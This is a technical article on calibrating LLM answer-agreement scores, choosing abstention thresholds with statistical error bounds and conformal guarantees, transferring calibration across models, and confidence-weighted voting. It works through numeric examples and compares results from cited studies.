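Suppose a researcher draws ten samples for each of 200 labelled problems, and the top answer's share of the samples takes only four different values across the problems. The last three columns give the corrected probabilities from three common methods.

| Leading share | Problems | Right | Histogram bins | Isotonic regression | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
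| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.575 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

*Histogram binning* is the simplest method. It replaces each share with the accuracy on the problems in its bin, so a share of 0.8 becomes 28/50, or 0.56. It assumes nothing about how accuracy depends on the share, but each estimate uses only the problems in one bin. With 50 problems, the estimate of 0.56 has a standard error of 0.07. Answers with a share of 0.6 also get a slightly higher estimate than those with 0.8, probably by chance.

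*Isotonic regression* rules this out by requiring that the probability never falls as the share rises. It merges neighbouring bins that break this rule. Here the two middle bins together have 46 right answers out of 80, so both get a probability of 0.575.

*Logistic fitting* uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × share))

The best fit has a = −1.92 and b = 3.40. This method needs the fewest labelled problems because it estimates only two numbers, but it gives inaccurate probabilities if accuracy doesn't follow such a curve. In the example, it gives a probability of 0.69 to answers with a share of 0.8, although only 56% of them were right. A logistic fit is probably the safest choice with a hundred or so labelled problems, and isotonic regression with thousands.

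Temperature scaling, a related method, divides the log-odds of a score by one fitted number. It works poorly for the leading share because it can't adjust the scores of unanimous answers, which are often the ones that most need correcting. A unanimous answer has a share of 1, which has infinite log-odds and stays at 1 whatever the fitted number is.

### Answers with the same share stay tied

In the example, all 100 unanimous answers get the same probability, although 15 of them are wrong. With histogram bins, that probability is 0.85, which is accurate for the group but doesn't help identify the 15 wrong answers. No function of the share alone can identify them, because all 100 answers have the same share.

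A correction that always rises with the share, such as the logistic curve here, also keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can add ties but never separates answers that were already tied. Separating them requires more samples or a different signal.

### Choosing a threshold

If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold for accepting an answer can be calculated from the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of having a person check it. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a check, the system should accept answers with a probability above 0.8, which in the example means the unanimous ones. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 0.9, and a person should check every answer in the example.

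Shukla and colleagues plan to use two thresholds for RAFS. The system would accept answers that score above the upper threshold if uncertainty is low, send those that score below the lower threshold for review or a new attempt, and otherwise abstain.

Often the user sets a target error rate α instead. If the model's error rate μ is higher than α, the system has to withhold some answers, even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum fraction as (μ − α)/(1 − α) when each answer is simply right or wrong. For a 10% target, that is 15.6% of answers for a model that is wrong 24% of the time, and 35.6% for one that is wrong 42% of the time. An agreement score will usually require withholding more, since some of the withheld answers will be right. In the example, no agreement threshold reaches 10%,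 because even the unanimous answers are wrong 15% of the time.

### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

Suppose a researcher fixes a threshold in advance, tests it on new labelled problems, and finds no errors among the accepted answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of n accepted answers with no errors would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 accepted answers without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%.

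Only accepted problems count toward the 59. If the threshold accepts 40% of problems, the researcher needs about 150 labelled problems to get 59 accepted ones. Several samples for one problem count as one problem.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row. Planning a larger test that allows some errors is often better. Supporting the same claim takes 93 accepted problems with one error, or 124 with two.

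Small tests can support only weak claims. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) set a 15% limit on the share of accepted questions that were unanswerable. One of 28 accepted questions was unanswerable, an observed rate of under 4%, but the upper bound on the true rate was 16%, so every method tested on Qwen2.5-3B failed to meet the limit.

### Searching for a threshold on the same data

These bounds no longer hold if the researcher tries several thresholds on the test problems and reports one that passes. Suppose the score is useless and the true error rate is exactly 5% at every threshold. One threshold accepts 59 problems and passes only if none of the answers is wrong. A looser one accepts 93 and passes with at most one error, and a third accepts 124 and passes with at most two. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 9%, and it rises with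 every further threshold.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of problems and test it on another. A researcher with too few problems to split can divide the allowed risk by the number of thresholds. For ten thresholds, each needs 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 accepted problems without an error instead of 59. Another valid method is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure.

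*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a natural rule that calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and uses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. Such a rule achieves its stated confidence level only if the bounds account for the search over thresholds.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in LEC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. For a target error rate of 20%, LEC subtracts 0.2 from a running total for each accepted right answer and adds 0.8 for each accepted wrong one. It then picks the most permissive threshold with a total of −1 or less. But the error rate can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the most permissive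 threshold that passes may have passed by luck. In an artificial example with 25 calibration problems, LEC's exact error rate was 20.8%.

That violation is small, but avoiding it can mean withholding many more answers. The replacement method proposes thresholds, certifies a safe starting point and makes the final choice, using a separate set of data for each step. The researchers tested both methods with a 20% target, using scores based on token probabilities rather than sampled agreement.

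| Model and question set | LEC: answers accepted | LEC: error rate | Replacement: answers accepted | Replacement: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

On TriviaQA, the guarantee left almost nothing to accept, although LEC's measured error rate was also within the target.

### Conformal abstention

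*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a threshold, with a guarantee that holds even if the score is badly calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied one to agreement. Google's Gemini Pro gave a greedy answer to each question and ten more at a temperature of 0.9. The score was how many of the ten the model itself judged to match the greedy answer, and the system abstained if the score was below the threshold.

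To set the threshold, the program counts the wrong answers that the system would give on n labelled questions, and chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the next question also gets a wrong answer. The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new question is then no more likely to cause an error than any of the others. Questions are exchangeable if they are a random sample from the same source. Exchangeability can fail if users start asking harder questions than those in the labelled set, or if the provider updates the model after calibration.

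The guarantee limits wrong answers as a fraction of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. For the 200 problems in the earlier example and a 10% limit, the rule allows up to 19 wrong answers. Accepting only unanimous answers gives 15 wrong answers, and lowering the threshold to 0.8 gives 37, so the system answers only when the samples are unanimous. It then answers 7.5% of all questions wrongly, but 15% of the answers a user sees are wrong. A user who reads "error rate below 10%" would probably expect fewer than 10% of the answers they see to be wrong.

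The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from a particular set may do worse. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested versions of the guarantee that use more cautious bounds and hold with high probability.

They report that the method reliably kept the error rate within its limit on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a reasoning task with longer answers. On Temporal Sequences, it abstained much less than a threshold on the response's log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two did about equally well. The limit applies to errors as the grader counts them. The grader for Temporal Sequences made four mistakes on 100 responses that the researchers checked by hand, so they allow for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points higher than measured.

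### Does a correction work on another model?

A correction fitted on one model may not suit another, because the same share of agreeing answers can correspond to a different accuracy in each. Althoubi tested this with a *selector*, a formula that combines agreement with five other signals into one probability. He fitted it on MATH-500 for one family of models and applied it to another family on the other four problem sets. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

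| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148, 0.819 | 0.343, 0.837 | 0.142, 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264, 0.813 | 0.097, 0.870 | 0.152, 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189, 0.806 | 0.097, 0.864 | 0.099, 0.843 |

The selector fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo-3. Its ranking of the answers was only slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.870. Ranking was also little affected in most of the other transfers, but not from Gemma-3 to Qwen3. Transfer doesn't always worsen calibration, since the selector fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own.

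Differences in accuracy may be part of the explanation. The Gemma-3 models, which don't have a reasoning stage, got 20% to 24% of their AIME samples right, while the Olmo-3 models got over 70% right. A formula fitted on the weaker models could easily underestimate how often the stronger ones are right.

If higher agreement still goes with higher accuracy on the new model, a new logistic or isotonic fit on its answers to labelled problems can correct the probabilities. It also makes sense to refit after changing the number of samples, the temperature or the normaliser, because each of these changes the agreement shares. A threshold copied from another model could be far too strict or too lenient.

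### Do other signals help?

Another signal might separate answers with the same share. Althoubi's selector combined agreement with a probe of the model's activations, token entropy, the answer's log-probability, response length and a count of hedging words. Over all five problem sets, including the one used for fitting, its AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four new sets, the average difference was −0.0003, and the selector did worse than agreement alone for five of the eight models.

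One reason is that a signal can mean different things in different models. The selector for Qwen3-8B counted a high log-probability as evidence for an answer when reasoning was off and as evidence against it when reasoning was on, although the model's weights were the same.

Two differences between the methods could explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that averaging agreement with stated confidence substantially improved the AUROC, even with two samples. Althoubi's selector did not include stated confidence, and the plain average had no fitted weights that could fail on new problems.

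*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports a larger gain from combining three different models. A small neural network chose among their answers using the similarity of the responses, reasoning-quality scores, stated confidence and each model's past accuracy. Its choices were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a majority vote and 55.6% for the best single model on each question set. Removing the similarity features from a simpler version lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, more than removing any other group of features.

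The gain over the best single model, 4.6 points, is the fairer measure, since the majority vote did worse than that model. The system needs labelled problems for training and must be retrained whenever one of the models changes. The figures also warrant some caution, because each test set has only 200 questions and Kallem describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817.

### Weighting the votes

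A second signal can also change which answer wins. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed *Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency* (CISC), which gives each sample a confidence score c and weights its vote in proportion to e^(c/T). T is a tuning parameter, unrelated to the sampling temperature. When T is very large, all votes count almost equally, and when it is close to zero, the most confident sample's answer wins.

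Suppose three samples answer 40 to the question about Henry's bike trip, each with a confidence of 0.5, and two answer 25, each with a confidence of 0.9. At T = 1, the totals are 4.95 for 40 and 4.92 for 25, so the wrong answer narrowly wins. At T = 0.5, the totals are 8.2 for 40 and 12.1 for 25, so the correct answer, 25, wins.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and a varied set of reasoning tasks. They tuned T for each model and confidence score on a tenth of the data. The table shows average results for weighted votes of ten samples. The last column shows how often a right sample had higher confidence than a wrong sample for the same question.

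| Confidence score | Samples a plain vote needs for the same accuracy | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy at ten samples | Right sample has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| Probability of the response | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% | 59.0% |
| p(True) | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% | 62.3% |

The last column predicts the savings. Even p(True) picked the right sample in only 62% of pairs, but small advantages add up over ten votes. The extra computation is small if the software can reuse its work on the response, because the model then processes a prompt of about 20 tokens and generates one more token.

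Althoubi found no such benefit. He compared seven weighted votes with a plain vote on eight models and five problem sets, for 280 comparisons, with eight samples per problem. No weighted vote was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

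The two results conflict less than they seem to. Plain voting gains very little accuracy between 10 and 19 samples, so a method that is only slightly more accurate can match it with over 40% fewer samples. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a relative gain of 1.1% is less than one percentage point, or about four more right answers on a test of 500 problems.

Althoubi's individual tests could hardly have detected a gain that small. If the two votes differ on 1.5% of 500 problems, that is about eight problems, but a weighted vote would need roughly 14 differences, all in its favour, to pass a correction for 280 tests. His overall figures are compatible with a small benefit. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where the two differed, which implies a gain of about 0.2 percentage points, or slightly more if both were sometimes wrong.

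That is still less than CISC gained, and the choice of models and signals may explain the remaining difference. Half of Althoubi's models used a reasoning mode and had few errors left to fix on MATH-500. His weights came from six types of signal, several of which have little to do with whether one sample is better than another. He fitted the combined signal on MATH-500 only, while Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on questions from the same sets they tested. Althoubi tested only weighting, so his results don't apply to methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

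Other studies also found small gains from weighting votes. Huang and colleagues, who trained p(True) to match agreement among samples, compared weighted and plain votes at 16 samples in nine combinations of model and question set. Weighting changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 0.7. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), plain voting over 16 samples was right on 78.6% of TriviaQA questions, weighted voting on 79.1%, and taking the single most confident sample on 77.8%. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains that another score failed in a similar way because picking one response loses the cancelling of errors that makes voting work.

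The right answer was among the 16 samples for 87.2% of the TriviaQA questions, so weighting achieved only about a twentieth of the gain possible from always picking the right answer when it was present. Weighted voting with p(True) is worth trying when samples are expensive and the provider reveals token probabilities, mainly to reduce the number of samples needed.
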